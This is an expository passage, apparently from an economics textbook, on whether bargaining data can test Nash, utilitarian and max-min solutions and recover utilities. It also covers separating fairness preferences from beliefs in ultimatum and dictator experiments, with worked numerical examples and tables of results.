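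Observers rarely know the utilities. In *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, Chambers and Echenique (2014) asked what the three solutions predict when observers see only how money was divided, and the disagreement point is fixed and the same for everyone, say $0 each. They assumed that more money is always better, each extra dollar is worth less than the last, and the first small amount is so valuable that nobody ends up with nothing while someone else gets something.

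They proved that any finite record either fits all three solutions or refutes all three. A record fits if and only if it is *co-monotonic*, which means that whenever one player gets more in one division than in another, so does every other player, and that if one player gets nothing, they all get nothing. Divisions of (6, 4) and (11, 9) satisfy this condition because both players get more in the second. Adding (12, 7) refutes all three solutions because player 1 gets more than in (11, 9) and player 2 gets less.

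Each solution implies co-monotonicity for a different reason. In the utilitarian solution, an extra dollar must be worth the same to both players, since otherwise moving money between them would raise the sum of their utilities. If player 1 gets more than before, an extra dollar is worth less to him, so it must also be worth less to player 2, which means she has more too. In the max-min solution, the two utilities are equal, so if one rises, the other must too. In the Nash solution, an extra dollar must raise both players' gains by the same proportion. That proportion falls as a player's share grows, so the shares must again rise together.

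To prove the converse, Chambers and Echenique construct utilities that give the players equal utility and equal marginal utility at every observed division. One can do this by hand for (6, 4) and (11, 9). Let player 1's utility be 8(*x*/6)^(3/4) up to $6, and let player 2's be 4√*x* up to $4. Both functions start at 0 and reach 8 with a slope of 1. Let *t* dollars beyond those amounts add 2√(1 + *t*) − 2 to each player's utility. At (11, 9), each player has $5 more than at (6, 4), so both have a utility of about 10.9 and a slope of about 0.41.

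With these utilities, no other division of the same sum gives a higher total utility, because an extra dollar is worth the same to both players and each further dollar is worth less. The two players' utilities are equal, so the smaller can't rise unless the total does. Their product can't rise either, since two numbers with a given total have the largest product when they are equal. The same pair of utility functions therefore fits all three solutions. According to Chambers and Echenique, it also fits any other goal that treats the players symmetrically, rises with both utilities, and never ranks an uneven pair of utilities above an even pair with the same total.

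Co-monotonicity is a weak requirement. Two people who always split money 60 to 40 out of habit satisfy it, though they may not be maximising anything. Giving one player more weight than the other adds no predictions, because the analyst can absorb the weights by rescaling the utilities. Without the assumption that each extra dollar is worth less than the last, the utilitarian solution no longer requires even co-monotonicity. If each player's utility equals the money they receive, every division of $10 has a total utility of 10, so the solution allows any of them.

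### Changing the disagreement point

Records in which the disagreement point varies can separate the three solutions. In the utilitarian solution, *u*₁(*d*₁) and *u*₂(*d*₂) are constants, so they don't affect which division has the largest total, as long as both players end up with more than their disagreement payoffs. Suppose two people split $10 evenly when failing to agree would leave both with nothing, but split it 7 to 3 when failing to agree would leave player 1 with $4 and player 2 with nothing. If each extra dollar is worth less than the last, the utilitarian solution predicts the same division in both cases, so this record refutes it. The other two solutions fit the record if the players' utilities equal their money, because each player then receives their disagreement payoff plus half of the remaining money.

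A two-stage negotiation can distinguish the max-min solution from Nash's. Suppose two players negotiate over how to divide $9, getting nothing if they fail to agree. They then negotiate over a total of $18, keeping their first agreement if the new talks fail. Under the max-min solution, both players gain the same amount of utility at each stage, so their total gains are also equal and the final division is the same as if they had negotiated over $18 from the start. Under the Nash solution, the final division can differ. If player 1's utility is the square root of his money and player 2's utility equals her money, player 1 gets $6 from a single negotiation over $18 but about $7.07 from two stages.

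### Bargaining power or curvature?

A player may get a small share because he is a weak negotiator, or because extra money soon loses its value for him. The generalised Nash solution represents negotiating strength with a number *p* between 0 and 1. It maximises

[*u*₁(*x*₁) − *u*₁(*d*₁)]^*p* × [*u*₂(*x*₂) − *u*₂(*d*₂)]^(1−*p*),

so player 1's bargaining power is *p* and player 2's is 1 − *p*. Equal power, with *p* = ½, gives the ordinary Nash solution.

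Return to the $9 with nothing on failure, and let player 2's utility equal her money throughout. If player 1's utility is √*x* and power is equal, the condition for a maximum is

1/(2*x*) = 1/(9 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 3. If player 1's utility is simply *x* and he has one-third of the power, the condition is

(1/3)/*x* = (2/3)/(9 − *x*),

which also gives 3. Replacing 9 with any other sum yields one-third of that sum in both cases. As long as failure leaves both players with nothing, the two explanations are observationally equivalent.

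Now promise player 1 $1 if the talks fail. With square-root utility and equal power, the condition becomes

1/[2√*x*(√*x* − 1)] = 1/(9 − *x*), or 3*x* − 2√*x* − 9 = 0.

The solution is √*x* = (2 + √112)/6 ≈ 2.097, so player 1 gets about $4.40. With linear utility and one-third of the power, it becomes

(1/3)/(*x* − 1) = (2/3)/(9 − *x*),

so 3*x* = 11 and player 1 gets about $3.67. The table adds a player who has most of the bargaining power but whose utility flattens even faster.

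| Player 1's utility | Player 1's power | Share of $9, nothing on failure | Share of $9, $1 on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1/3 | $3.00 | $3.67 |
| √*x* | 1/2 | $3.00 | $4.40 |
| *x*^(1/4) | 2/3 | $3.00 | $5.34 |

The promised dollar helps most when player 1's utility flattens quickly. If he has square-root utility, he gets 1.73 units from $3 and 1 unit from the first dollar, so a guaranteed dollar removes more than half of what he would lose if the talks failed. If his utility is linear, the guaranteed dollar removes a third of that loss.

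An analyst who assumed linear utility would misinterpret the square-root player's shares. She would set his bargaining power at one-third to explain a share of $3, then raise it to about 0.42 to explain $4.40. She would conclude that the promised dollar had made him a better negotiator, when it had only changed his disagreement payoff.

### Unknown disagreement points

In these examples, the observer knew the disagreement point, meaning what each player would get if they failed to agree. Outside the laboratory, observers often don't know this. A union's alternative to a wage deal may be a strike of uncertain length, and a couple's may range from an unpleasant evening to a divorce. Chiappori and Donni (2006) showed in *Learning from a Piece of Pie* that if the disagreement point can be anything, the only testable implication of Nash bargaining is that the players divide the whole sum.

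The proof starts with any record of divisions and any increasing, concave utilities. For each negotiation that succeeded, it sets each player's utility on failure equal to the utility of the share that player received. The observed division is then the only one that leaves neither player worse off than failure, so it is the Nash solution. For each negotiation that failed, it sets the utilities on failure so high that no division could match both. The argument works for any bargaining theory in which nobody accepts less than they could get by walking away.

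The result doesn't depend on assuming that nobody gained from agreeing. If player *i*'s utility on failure is *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *c* *u*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) for some small positive *c*, both players gain from the agreement. A further dollar would raise either gain by the same proportion, 1/*c*, so the observed division is again the Nash solution. For example, the divisions (6, 4), (11, 9) and (12, 7) together refuted all three solutions when failure always left both players with nothing. With linear utilities, they all fit Nash bargaining if failure would have given the players (5, 3), (10, 8) and (11, 6).

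The construction works for any pair of utilities, so the divisions also reveal nothing about the players' utilities. A researcher who doesn't know the disagreement points can assume, as Chambers and Echenique suggest, that they stayed the same. Co-monotonicity then becomes a joint test of the bargaining theory and that assumption. If a record contains (11, 9) and (12, 7), the players may not be following any of the three solutions, or player 1 may have found a better alternative between the two negotiations.

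### Restrictions that make the theory testable

Earlier empirical work usually made Nash bargaining testable by assuming that both players' utilities equal their money. Player 1's share is then

*x*₁ = (*y* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

Chiappori and Donni object that if the data reject this formula, the reason may be the assumption of linear utility rather than Nash bargaining. They replace linearity with two weaker restrictions. The players' utilities if they fail to agree must not depend on the size of the sum, and each player must have at least one characteristic or payment that affects only that player's utilities. In an experiment, the amounts the experimenter promises to pay each player if they fail to agree can satisfy both restrictions.

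One prediction is that both players get more when the sum grows. Another links the divisions from different negotiations, such as four between the same two people.

| Sum | Player 1 gets on failure | Player 2 gets on failure | Agreed division |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $1 | $0 | (5, 4) |
| $10 | $2 | $0 | (6, 4) |
| $12 | $1 | $3 | (5, 7) |
| $13 | $2 | $3 | ? |

At a Nash solution, a further dollar raises both players' gains by the same proportion. Player 2's share and failure payment are the same in the first two negotiations, so her proportion is the same in both, and so is player 1's. Player 1 therefore has the same proportion at $6 with $2 on failure as at $5 with $1 on failure. In the third negotiation, player 1 gets $5 with $1 on failure and player 2 gets $7 with $3 on failure, so these proportions are equal too. Player 1's proportion at $6 with $2 on failure must then equal player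 2's at $7 with $3 on failure, so the last division must be (6, 7). Any other division refutes Nash bargaining, whatever the players' utilities are.

An econometrician with survey data would test a smooth version of this prediction. Suppose she models player 1's fraction of the sum as a logistic function of one variable for each player, the squares of the two variables, and their product. (A logistic function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1.) Nash bargaining implies that the coefficient on the product is zero.

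Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011), in their revised *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, prove that the conditions are also sufficient, so any smooth division rule that satisfies them fits Nash bargaining for some utilities. But many other theories imply the same conditions, including Nash bargaining with unequal bargaining power and the max-min and utilitarian solutions. In the earlier example, the utilitarian solution could not explain why someone's share rose with their failure payment. Here it can, because the variable that affects a player's position if bargaining fails may also affect how much that player values an agreed share, as a worker's education might. The theories are therefore observationally equivalent again.

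It also prevents the observer from recovering the utilities. Chiappori and colleagues show that any record that fits Nash bargaining is consistent with a continuum of different utility functions. For example, suppose two people split every sum evenly and would get nothing if they failed to agree. They could both have linear utility, square-root utility, or any other increasing and concave utility function, as long as it is the same for both.

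### Restrictions that recover the utilities

One way to recover a player's utility is to know the other's. Chiappori and Donni suggest wage talks as an application, because it is reasonable to assume that a firm's utility is linear in profit, while the same assumption about workers is much more doubtful. With equal power and a linear player 2, the Nash condition is

*u*₁′(*x*₁) / [*u*₁(*x*₁) − *u*₁(*d*₁)] = 1/(*x*₂ − *d*₂).

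The observer can calculate the right side from the record. Suppose both players get nothing if they fail to agree, and player 1 always receives a third of the sum. Then *x*₂ is twice *x*₁, so the right side equals 1/(2*x*₁). If we set *u*₁(0) at 0, only √*x* and its multiples grow at this proportional rate, so player 1 has square-root utility. This inference requires equal power, because linear utility and less power for player 1 led to the same divisions in the earlier example.

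The other way is to find variables that affect what players get if bargaining fails but not how they value an agreed share. Payments promised in case of failure are a natural example, because a player who has just received $5 from a deal has little reason to care what he would have got without one. Chiappori and Donni prove that if each player has such a variable, the divisions determine both players' utilities up to a positive affine transformation, with one exception. Chiappori and colleagues extend the result to unequal bargaining power, provided that power doesn't change with the failure payments.

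This result is surprising because choices without risk normally reveal only a ranking, while these divisions also reveal the relative sizes of utility differences. The extra information comes from assuming that the players follow the Nash bargaining rule. Changing a player's utility function from √*x* to *x* doesn't affect how the player ranks amounts of money, but it changes the product of the players' gains and therefore the division that Nash bargaining predicts.

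The same assumption rules out some models that look harmless. The logistic formula above makes player 1's fraction of the sum independent of the sum's size. If failure payments don't affect how players value an agreed share, Nash bargainers could follow this formula only if the fraction were also independent of the failure payments. An econometrician could fit the formula to her data, find a coefficient of zero on the product, and report support for Nash bargaining without noticing that her model requires failure payments to change how players value an agreed share.

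The exception in the 2006 result is *exponential utility*. Suppose both players have the utility −e^(−*mx*) with the same positive *m*, where a larger *m* means that extra money loses its value faster. Player 1's marginal utility is *m*e^(−*mx*₁), and his gain is e^(−*md*₁) − e^(−*mx*₁). Dividing the first by the second gives

*m* / (e^(*m*(*x*₁ − *d*₁)) − 1).

The expression for player 2 is the same but with *x*₂ − *d*₂. The two are equal exactly when *x*₁ − *d*₁ = *x*₂ − *d*₂, so player 1's share is (*y* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2. This is the formula for linear utility, and it does not depend on *m*. So no record of sums, failure payments and divisions can show whether such players have linear utility or quickly value extra money less.

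The 2011 revision states the recovery result without this exception, but the exception is still needed because exponential utilities satisfy the revised result's conditions, and two different values of *m* give utility functions that are not rescalings of each other. The published article, Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2012), also called *Learning from a Piece of Pie*, retains the broader claims that Nash bargaining is untestable in the most general case, that mild restrictions make it testable, and that stronger ones make it possible to recover the utilities.

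The later versions also allow for unrecorded differences between pairs. They add a random amount to each player's gain, so pairs with the same sum and failure payments can reach different divisions. If the random amounts are independent of the failure payments, given the sum and any characteristics the players share, the distribution of divisions determines the utilities up to a positive affine transformation. This method can even distinguish exponential utilities with different values of *m*. The observer compares how strongly each player's failure payment shifts the chance that player 1 gets less than a given amount. That comparison depends on the players' marginal utilities at the shares in question, which vary with *m*. As with noisy choices between options, however, the extra information comes from an assumption about the noise, in this case that it adds to utility rather than, say,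 to the money itself.

Even a correctly recovered utility curve might describe only how a person bargains, because riskless negotiation doesn't show whether the same curve describes their choices among gambles. Chiappori and his co-authors propose testing this with an experiment in which subjects first choose between lotteries and then bargain in pairs with different failure payments. The experimenter could then compare the two estimates of each person's utility.

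This would also avoid a weakness in an older design. In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had subjects bargain over the chances of winning a prize instead of over money. If subjects maximise expected utility, their utility is linear in the probability of winning, so the experimenter doesn't need to estimate their utility curves. But subjects in other experiments often violate expected utility, so a failed prediction could mean either that the bargaining theory is wrong or that the subjects didn't maximise expected utility.

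### A laboratory test

Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *Nash bargained consumption decisions*, tested Nash bargaining without assuming any particular utility function. Their subjects, 116 first-year business economics students in Leuven, Belgium, bargained over snacks and drinks instead of money. Each student first picked a favourite drink and a favourite food, then made nine individual choices, splitting 12 to 24 tokens between the two items at different prices.

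The experimenters then matched the students at random into 58 pairs. Each pair made nine joint decisions at the same prices, with a budget equal to their two individual budgets plus 10 tokens. If either student rejected the joint plan, both would receive what they had chosen individually at those prices, so the experimenters knew the disagreement point for every decision. The students expected to receive the food and drink from one of their decisions. The published analysis covers only the 48 pairs that agreed every time.

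The analysis builds on Afriat's method. Each student's individual choices must satisfy GARP, and so must each student's part of the joint choices. In this setting, the condition on the joint choices is equivalent to efficiency, meaning that no other way of spending the budget could have made one student better off without making the other worse off. Nash bargaining also requires that an extra token would raise both students' gains by the same proportion. This is hard to check exactly, so Cherchye and colleagues calculated lower and upper bounds on the share of pairs that satisfied the full test.

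They also repeated each test at values of Afriat's index below 1, which allow for some error. They then applied the tests to 1,000 sets of random choices to see how demanding the tests were.

| Test | Index | Subjects or pairs that passed | Random choices that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual choices consistent | 1 | 78% | 81% |
| | 0.95 | 91% | 61% |
| | 0.90 | 96% | 41% |
| Joint choices efficient | 1 | 77% | 84% |
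| | 0.95 | 96% | 66% |
| | 0.90 | 96% | 44% |
| Nash bargaining | 1 | 25–27% | 100% |
| | 0.95 | 75% | 100% |
| | 0.90 | 92% | 96–98% |

Cherchye and colleagues consider this strong support for Nash bargaining. They score each theory by adding the fraction of real pairs that pass to the fraction of random records that fail, then subtracting 1, so the highest possible score is 1. At an index of 0.90, Nash bargaining scores between 0.88 and 0.90, while efficiency alone scores 0.39. With no allowance for error, the ranking reverses, and Nash bargaining scores at most 0.27 while efficiency scores 0.61.

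The low exact pass rate is also weaker evidence against Nash bargaining than it seems. About 21 of the 96 students made inconsistent choices on their own, and a pair fails the full test if either member did so. Those students belonged to between 11 and 21 pairs. Another 11 pairs, possibly including some of the same ones, made inefficient joint choices. Since 35 or 36 pairs failed the full test, between 3 and 25 of them failed only because of the conditions specific to bargaining.

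For the same reason, the failure rate among random choices overstates how demanding those conditions are. Someone who picks at random usually fails the consistency requirements first. If the random individual and joint choices were independent, consistency and efficiency alone would have rejected about 99 per cent of the random records at an index of 1 and about 80 per cent at 0.90. The bargaining conditions do add something at 0.90, since the full test rejected at least 96 per cent there. It would be more informative to simulate pairs who choose efficiently but divide the benefits by another rule, such as maximising the sum of their utilities, and count how many pass as Nash bargainers.

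The test is harder to apply to real households because surveys rarely record what each partner would buy if they failed to agree. Without that information, Cherchye and colleagues find that Nash bargaining predicts nothing beyond efficiency, which matches the negative result for divisions of money. The test is again stricter than a test of efficiency alone if the researcher can assume that the utility each partner would get without an agreement stays constant over the period, or if she knows what income each would have after a split. Divorce law might help her estimate those incomes, but she would still need to know how much each partner consumes, and most household surveys record only what the couple buys together.

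## What an ultimatum offer reveals about the proposer

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers to divide a sum of money with a responder, who either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. The proposer has to guess what the responder will accept, so her offer reflects her beliefs as well as her objective.

If both players care only about their own money and the proposer knows this, she should offer the smallest amount she can, because the responder will prefer it to nothing. In experiments, proposers often offer half. Many economists took this as evidence that people prefer fair divisions. Manski (2002), in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games*, pointed out that a proposer who wants only money will also offer half if she expects responders to reject much smaller offers.

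### Six proposers, three offers

*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates the problem using three beliefs and two objectives, which are the proposer's own payment and the product of the two payments. The table applies Manski's formulas to a sum of $12, where *c* is the offer in dollars.

| Believed chance that the responder accepts *c* | Offer that maximises her own payment | Offer that maximises the product |
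|---|---|---|
| ½ + *c*/12, up to 1 | $3 | $6 |
| *c*/(12 − *c*), up to 1 | $6 | $6 |
| *c*/12 | $6 | $8 |

With the belief in the last row, for instance, a selfish proposer expects (12 − *c*) × *c*/12 dollars, which is largest at $6. Four of the six proposers offer $6, two with each objective, so we can't infer a proposer's objective from that offer. As with the bets on rain, a difference in beliefs can offset a difference in utility. Offers of $3 and $8 do identify the objective, but only because the list contains just three beliefs.

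Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning here that proposers know how often responders accept each offer. Manski finds this implausible as a general rule, because people forming expectations face the same difficulties as economists estimating the same quantity from limited data. A person playing the game for the first time has no record of acceptances. Castillo and Cross (2004), in *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments*, add that when researchers run an experiment to learn how many people of each type there are, assuming rational expectations means assuming that the subjects already know this.

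### A utility function for unequal payments

To say how much a proposer cares about fairness, economists need a utility function that includes the other player's payment. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a popular one in 1999. If *s* is the player's own payment and *o* is the other player's, it is

*U* = *s* − *α* max(*o* − *s*, 0) − *β* max(*s* − *o*, 0).

The parameter *α* measures how much a player dislikes each unit she is behind the other player, and *β* how much she dislikes each unit she is ahead. A selfish player has zero for both. A player with an *α* of 0.5 and a *β* of 0.3 values a split of 60 for herself and 40 for the other player at 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 54, and the reverse split at 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30.

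Only *β* matters for offers up to half, because the proposer never ends up with less than the responder. Each unit she gives away reduces her payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2*β* to her. If *β* is above ½, she wants to share equally even if the responder would accept anything. If *β* is below ½, she would rather keep everything, and she offers something only because the responder might otherwise refuse.

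Two proposers, Carl and Dana, each divide 100. Carl is selfish, and Dana has a *β* of 0.3. Dana is also more optimistic than Carl about what responders will accept, but both expect any offer below 20 to fail.

| Offer | Carl's chance × utility | Carl's expected utility | Dana's chance × utility | Dana's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 × 80 | 32 | 0.5 × 62 | 31 |
| 30 | 0.65 × 70 | 45.5 | 0.9 × 58 | 52.2 |
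| 40 | 0.90 × 60 | 54 | 1 × 54 | 54 |
| 50 | 1 × 50 | 50 | 1 × 50 | 50 |

Carl and Dana both offer 40. Carl would keep more if he weren't afraid of a refusal. Dana could offer 30 and still expect a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, but the larger gap between the two shares would make the risk not worth taking.

### Removing the veto

In a dictator game the other player can't refuse, so the proposer's beliefs about acceptance no longer matter. An ordinary dictator game still doesn't distinguish Carl from Dana, because both keep all 100. Dana would lose 1 for each unit she gave and gain only 0.6 from the smaller gap.

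Suppose the experimenter triples whatever Dana and Carl give. Each unit Dana gives lowers her payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 4, which is worth 1.2 to her. She gives 25, which leaves both players with 75, and stops there because giving more would put her behind. Carl still gives nothing. In general, if the experimenter multiplies gifts by *m*, a dictator gives when *β* is above 1/(1 + *m*). The threshold is ½ in the ordinary game and ¼ when gifts triple. A dictator with a *β* of 0.2 would still give nothing and so look selfish. Andreoni and Miller's budgets had the same limit.

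*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared ultimatum and dictator games, each with and without real payment. When subjects played for money, the outcomes of the two games differed significantly, and doubling the sum did not change this. Fairness alone therefore can't explain ultimatum offers, since a proposer who only wanted a fair division would give the same amount in both games. The results of both games were replicable when subjects were paid, but the ultimatum results were not replicable without payment.

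This comparison shows that fairness doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't show whether a particular proposer is a Carl or a Dana. It also relies on the assumption that removing the veto changes only the risk of refusal. Some people may feel more or less obliged to share with someone who has no say, in which case the dictator game would measure a somewhat different objective from the one behind their ultimatum offers.

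### Asking proposers what they expect

An experimenter can ask proposers about their uncertainty over which offers will be accepted, instead of removing it. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, did so in March 2004 with members of an internet panel that represents the Dutch population. They analysed 377 proposers and 335 responders in an ultimatum game over 1,000 points, worth €10. Proposers chose among eight offers, none of them exactly half, so anyone who wanted an even split had to give slightly more or slightly less. After choosing, they estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer. Responders said in advance which of the eight offers they would accept. Another 260 people divided the same sum as dictators.

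| Offer | Responders who would accept | Proposers who offered it | Dictators who gave it | Predicted share of dictators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| 150 | 15% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 32% | 4.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| 450 | 93% | 39.3% | 51.1% | 44.2% |
| 550 | 91% | 53.1% | 25.0% | 31.1% |
| 700 | 68% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 850 | 58% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

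Proposers offered 502 points on average and dictators gave 437, so the veto accounted for only about 65 points of the average offer in this population. The last column comes from a model that Bellemare and colleagues fitted to the ultimatum game alone. It extends the Fehr-Schmidt utility by letting *α* and *β* differ from person to person, and the dislike of a gap need not grow in proportion to the gap. The model multiplies the utility of each division by the proposer's own estimate of the probability that it will be accepted, then adds noise. To predict dictators' choices, Bellemare and colleagues kept the estimated preferences and set every probability of acceptance to 1.

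They then fitted a second model, which assumed rational expectations by giving every proposer the true acceptance rates. It predicted that 67.1 per cent of dictators would give nothing and that almost none would give 450.

A selfish proposer who knew the actual acceptance rates would offer 450, which earns about 510 points on average, against 224 from offering 300. The model with rational expectations can therefore explain an offer of 450 without any concern for fairness, and it predicts that the same person will keep everything when the responder can't refuse. But the chances of acceptance that proposers reported varied much less with the size of the offer. For the model's baseline group, the estimated chances are 42 per cent for an offer of 300 and 54 per cent for 450. A selfish proposer with those beliefs would expect 293 points from the lower offer and 299 from the higher one. Fear of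 refusal then can't explain why so few people offered 300, and the model attributes the higher offers to a dislike of getting more than the other person, which dictators share.

In the ultimatum game, the model using stated beliefs fitted offers better than the one assuming rational expectations, mainly for younger proposers. For people under 35, the rational expectations model overpredicted the share of offers of 150 by almost 11 percentage points and underpredicted the shares of 450 and 550 by 7.5 and 5.5 points. The two models fitted older proposers' offers about equally well.

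The estimates also suggest that different groups made similar offers for different reasons. If we ignore a curvature term that wasn't statistically significant, the estimated *β* is about 0.4 for a typical highly educated woman under 35 with a low income and no job. For a similar woman over 54, it is about 1.2, well above ½, the point at which someone shares equally without any threat of refusal. Bellemare and colleagues simulated four groups of men without jobs and found that all four would make nearly equal ultimatum offers, but that the young and highly educated would keep the most as dictators. On this account, young, educated proposers behaved more like Carl, while older, less educated ones shared because they wanted to.

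This matters for earlier estimates of *α* and *β*, which came mostly from students. To fit their function to laboratory results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 per cent of people have a *β* of 0, 30 per cent a *β* of 0.25 and 40 per cent a *β* of 0.6. The average, about 0.32, is close to what the Dutch data imply for the young and highly educated but too low for the population as a whole. The dislike of being behind, *α*, grew with the gap, but each further point added less than the last. The second model, which assumed rational expectations, showed no significant sign of this curvature, so Bellemare and colleagues would have missed it if they had used only that model.

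An observer who knows a proposer's beliefs exactly still can't determine *β* exactly from the offer. Given Carl's beliefs, any *β* from 0 to 0.22 leads to an offer of 40, and given Dana's, any *β* from 0.19 to 0.5 does. An observer who knew both sets of beliefs therefore couldn't rule out that both proposers have a *β* of 0.2.

Alternatively, Dana may be selfish but dislike risk. If her utility were the square root of her own payment, her beliefs would give expected utilities of about 4.5, 7.5, 7.7 and 7.1 for the four offers, and she would again offer 40. The Dutch model rules this out by assuming that utility is linear in the player's own payment when the gap is held fixed. The dictator results offer some reassurance, since dictators face no risk and gave roughly what the model predicted. But Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that other models of fairness might fit their data equally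 well.

### Whether to trust stated beliefs

People may not report the beliefs they act on, which would be a problem for this method. The Dutch experiment produced direct evidence that reported beliefs can be unreliable. The experimenters asked some proposers, chosen at random, how many people would accept each offer and asked the rest how many would reject it. Both sets of answers should have implied the same acceptance rates, but the rates were lower when the question was about acceptance. In the model, the difference is about 28 percentage points for an offer of 150 and 6 points for an offer of 450.

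Bellemare and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that the two wordings distort the answers equally in opposite directions, so true beliefs lie halfway between them. The reported beliefs can't confirm that assumption. If the answers about acceptance were closer to what proposers truly believed, proposers would have expected low offers to be refused more often, and fear of refusal would explain more of their behaviour. The estimates of *β* would then be too high.

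A proposer might also adjust her stated beliefs to justify an offer she has already made, but asking about her beliefs before the offer could change the offer. Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2010), in *Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions About Beliefs*, tested whether senders in an investment game adjusted their beliefs in this way. A sender could keep $6 or invest it. If she invested it, the experimenter doubled it and gave it to a responder, who could return any amount. About a third of the participants were observers, who made no decision they might want to justify but read the same instructions and answered the same questions about what responders would return. Their beliefs did not differ significantly from the senders' beliefs, but with only 38 senders, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

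Neither of these experiments paid people for accurate beliefs. Bellemare and colleagues cite studies in which such payments did not significantly change the answers. They also cite an experiment by Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter in which players' moves fitted their stated beliefs better than they fitted beliefs an analyst had inferred from past play. Stated beliefs can therefore be distorted and still be more accurate than inferred beliefs, which are the usual substitute.

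Assuming rational expectations seems to do more harm in some tasks than in others. Winter's *How Do Behavioral Assumptions Affect Structural Inference* reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects made a series of decisions over time. The assumption did not distort estimates of how heavily they discounted the future. But those subjects faced an individual decision problem, whereas a proposer must predict how a stranger will react to an offer.

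### Weak restrictions on preferences and beliefs

Another approach relies on neither stated beliefs nor rational expectations. In *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, Castillo, Cross and Freer make only one assumption about preferences, that they are *quasi-monotone*. A player with such preferences welcomes any change that raises both payments, as long as her own rises by at least as much as the other player's. This allows for selfishness and most forms of fairness. The paper also assumes that proposers know responders have quasi-monotone preferences, and that if every responder likes one division at least as much as another, a proposer thinks it at least as likely to be accepted.

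These assumptions make offers testable if the price of giving varies. Suppose a proposer has $24, and each dollar the responder receives costs the proposer 50 cents. She chooses $20 for herself and $8 for the responder. When she has $48 and each dollar the responder receives costs her $2, she chooses $8 for herself and $20 for the responder.

On the cheap budget, she could have proposed $12 for herself and $24 for the responder, which gives each of them $4 more than $8 for herself and $20 for the responder. Responders prefer the larger amounts, so she must think that proposal at least as likely to be accepted, and she prefers it too. She chose $20 for herself and $8 for the responder instead, which implies that she ranks that proposal above $8 and $20. On the expensive budget, she could have proposed $24 for herself and $12 for the responder, which gives each of them $4 more than $20 and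 $8, so her choice there implies the opposite ranking. No quasi-monotone preference fits both choices, whatever she believes within the stated limits.

Castillo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a proposer's choices from such budgets must satisfy GARP. They tested this with 83 students from economics courses at Georgetown University, who played nine ultimatum games. The sums ranged from $12 to $72, and the cost of giving the responder a dollar ranged from 20 cents to $5. Sixty-nine proposers never violated GARP, and nine more did so only by an arbitrarily small amount. The other five scored at least 0.8 on Afriat's index.

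Random choices would have failed the test about 90 per cent of the time. Castillo and his co-authors also simulated proposers who drew each offer from those that real subjects had made on the same budget. This is a harder comparison because it keeps common offers common and removes only each subject's consistency across budgets. The simulated proposers failed 81 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent of the real ones. In a replication with 40 subjects at Texas A&M University, 34 passed and four nearly did, although this group made noticeably larger offers.

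The data also supported the belief assumption fairly well. When the Georgetown students estimated how likely responders were to reject various divisions, 67 of the 83 gave estimates consistent with quasi-monotone responders. These estimates were unpaid and came in broad ranges, such as 31 to 70 per cent, which makes the test more lenient. The Texas students were paid for accuracy and stated exact probabilities. Three-quarters of them passed once the test allowed for errors of five percentage points.

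If a proposer passes the test, some preference and some belief can together explain her choices, but the test doesn't recover her whole preference. Her preference ranks combinations of a division and a chance of acceptance. She might prefer a 60–40 split that is sure to be accepted to a 70–30 split with a 90 per cent chance of acceptance. But she assigns only one probability of acceptance to each division, so an experimenter never sees how she would choose if the same division were more or less likely to be accepted. Castillo and colleagues note that even infinitely many experiments of this kind could not reveal the full ranking.

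Carl and Dana show how much an offer can leave hidden about the proposer's objective. If Dana's *β* stays at 0.3 but her chances of acceptance for offers of 20, 30, 40 and 50 change to about 0.516, 0.784, 1 and 1, her expected utilities become 32, 45.5, 54 and 50, the same as Carl's. She then makes the same offer as Carl and ranks all four offers as he does, by the same margins.

Carl's and Dana's choices can match on every budget. Suppose Carl thinks the chance of acceptance depends only on the ratio *r* of the responder's payment to the proposer's, that it rises smoothly between the values in his table, and that responders always accept at least an equal payment. Suppose the chance Dana expects is Carl's divided by 0.7 + 0.3*r* whenever *r* is below 1. Her utility is her own payment times 0.7 + 0.3*r*, so that factor cancels and her expected utility equals Carl's. Neither would ever offer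 the responder more than an equal payment. They will therefore make the same choices at every price and always satisfy GARP, even though only Carl is selfish.

An observer could still use Dana's and Carl's past offers to predict what they would offer with other budgets, as long as their beliefs stay the same. The predictions would fail in the dictator game with tripled gifts, where Dana gives 25 and Carl gives nothing.

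### Bounds without rational expectations

Researchers who don't know what proposers believe can still put bounds on how common each objective is. Suppose a population is made up of proposers like Manski's six, and 20 per cent offer $3, 70 per cent offer $6 and 10 per cent offer $8. Everyone who offers $3 must be selfish, and everyone who offers $8 must be maximising the product. Those who offer $6 could have either objective, so the selfish share is between 20 and 90 per cent. Castillo and Cross developed a method of this sort for games of proposal and response. It does not generally identify how many people of each type there are, but they report that its bounds are informative.

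The 2010 investment game shows how such bounds tighten. Bellemare and colleagues described each sender with two numbers: the weight she puts on a dollar of expected payment, and any further satisfaction she gets from investing, perhaps because it creates more money for the pair. Both are measured in units of noise, as in the logit model, but here the noise is normally distributed. Of the 38 senders, 24 invested.

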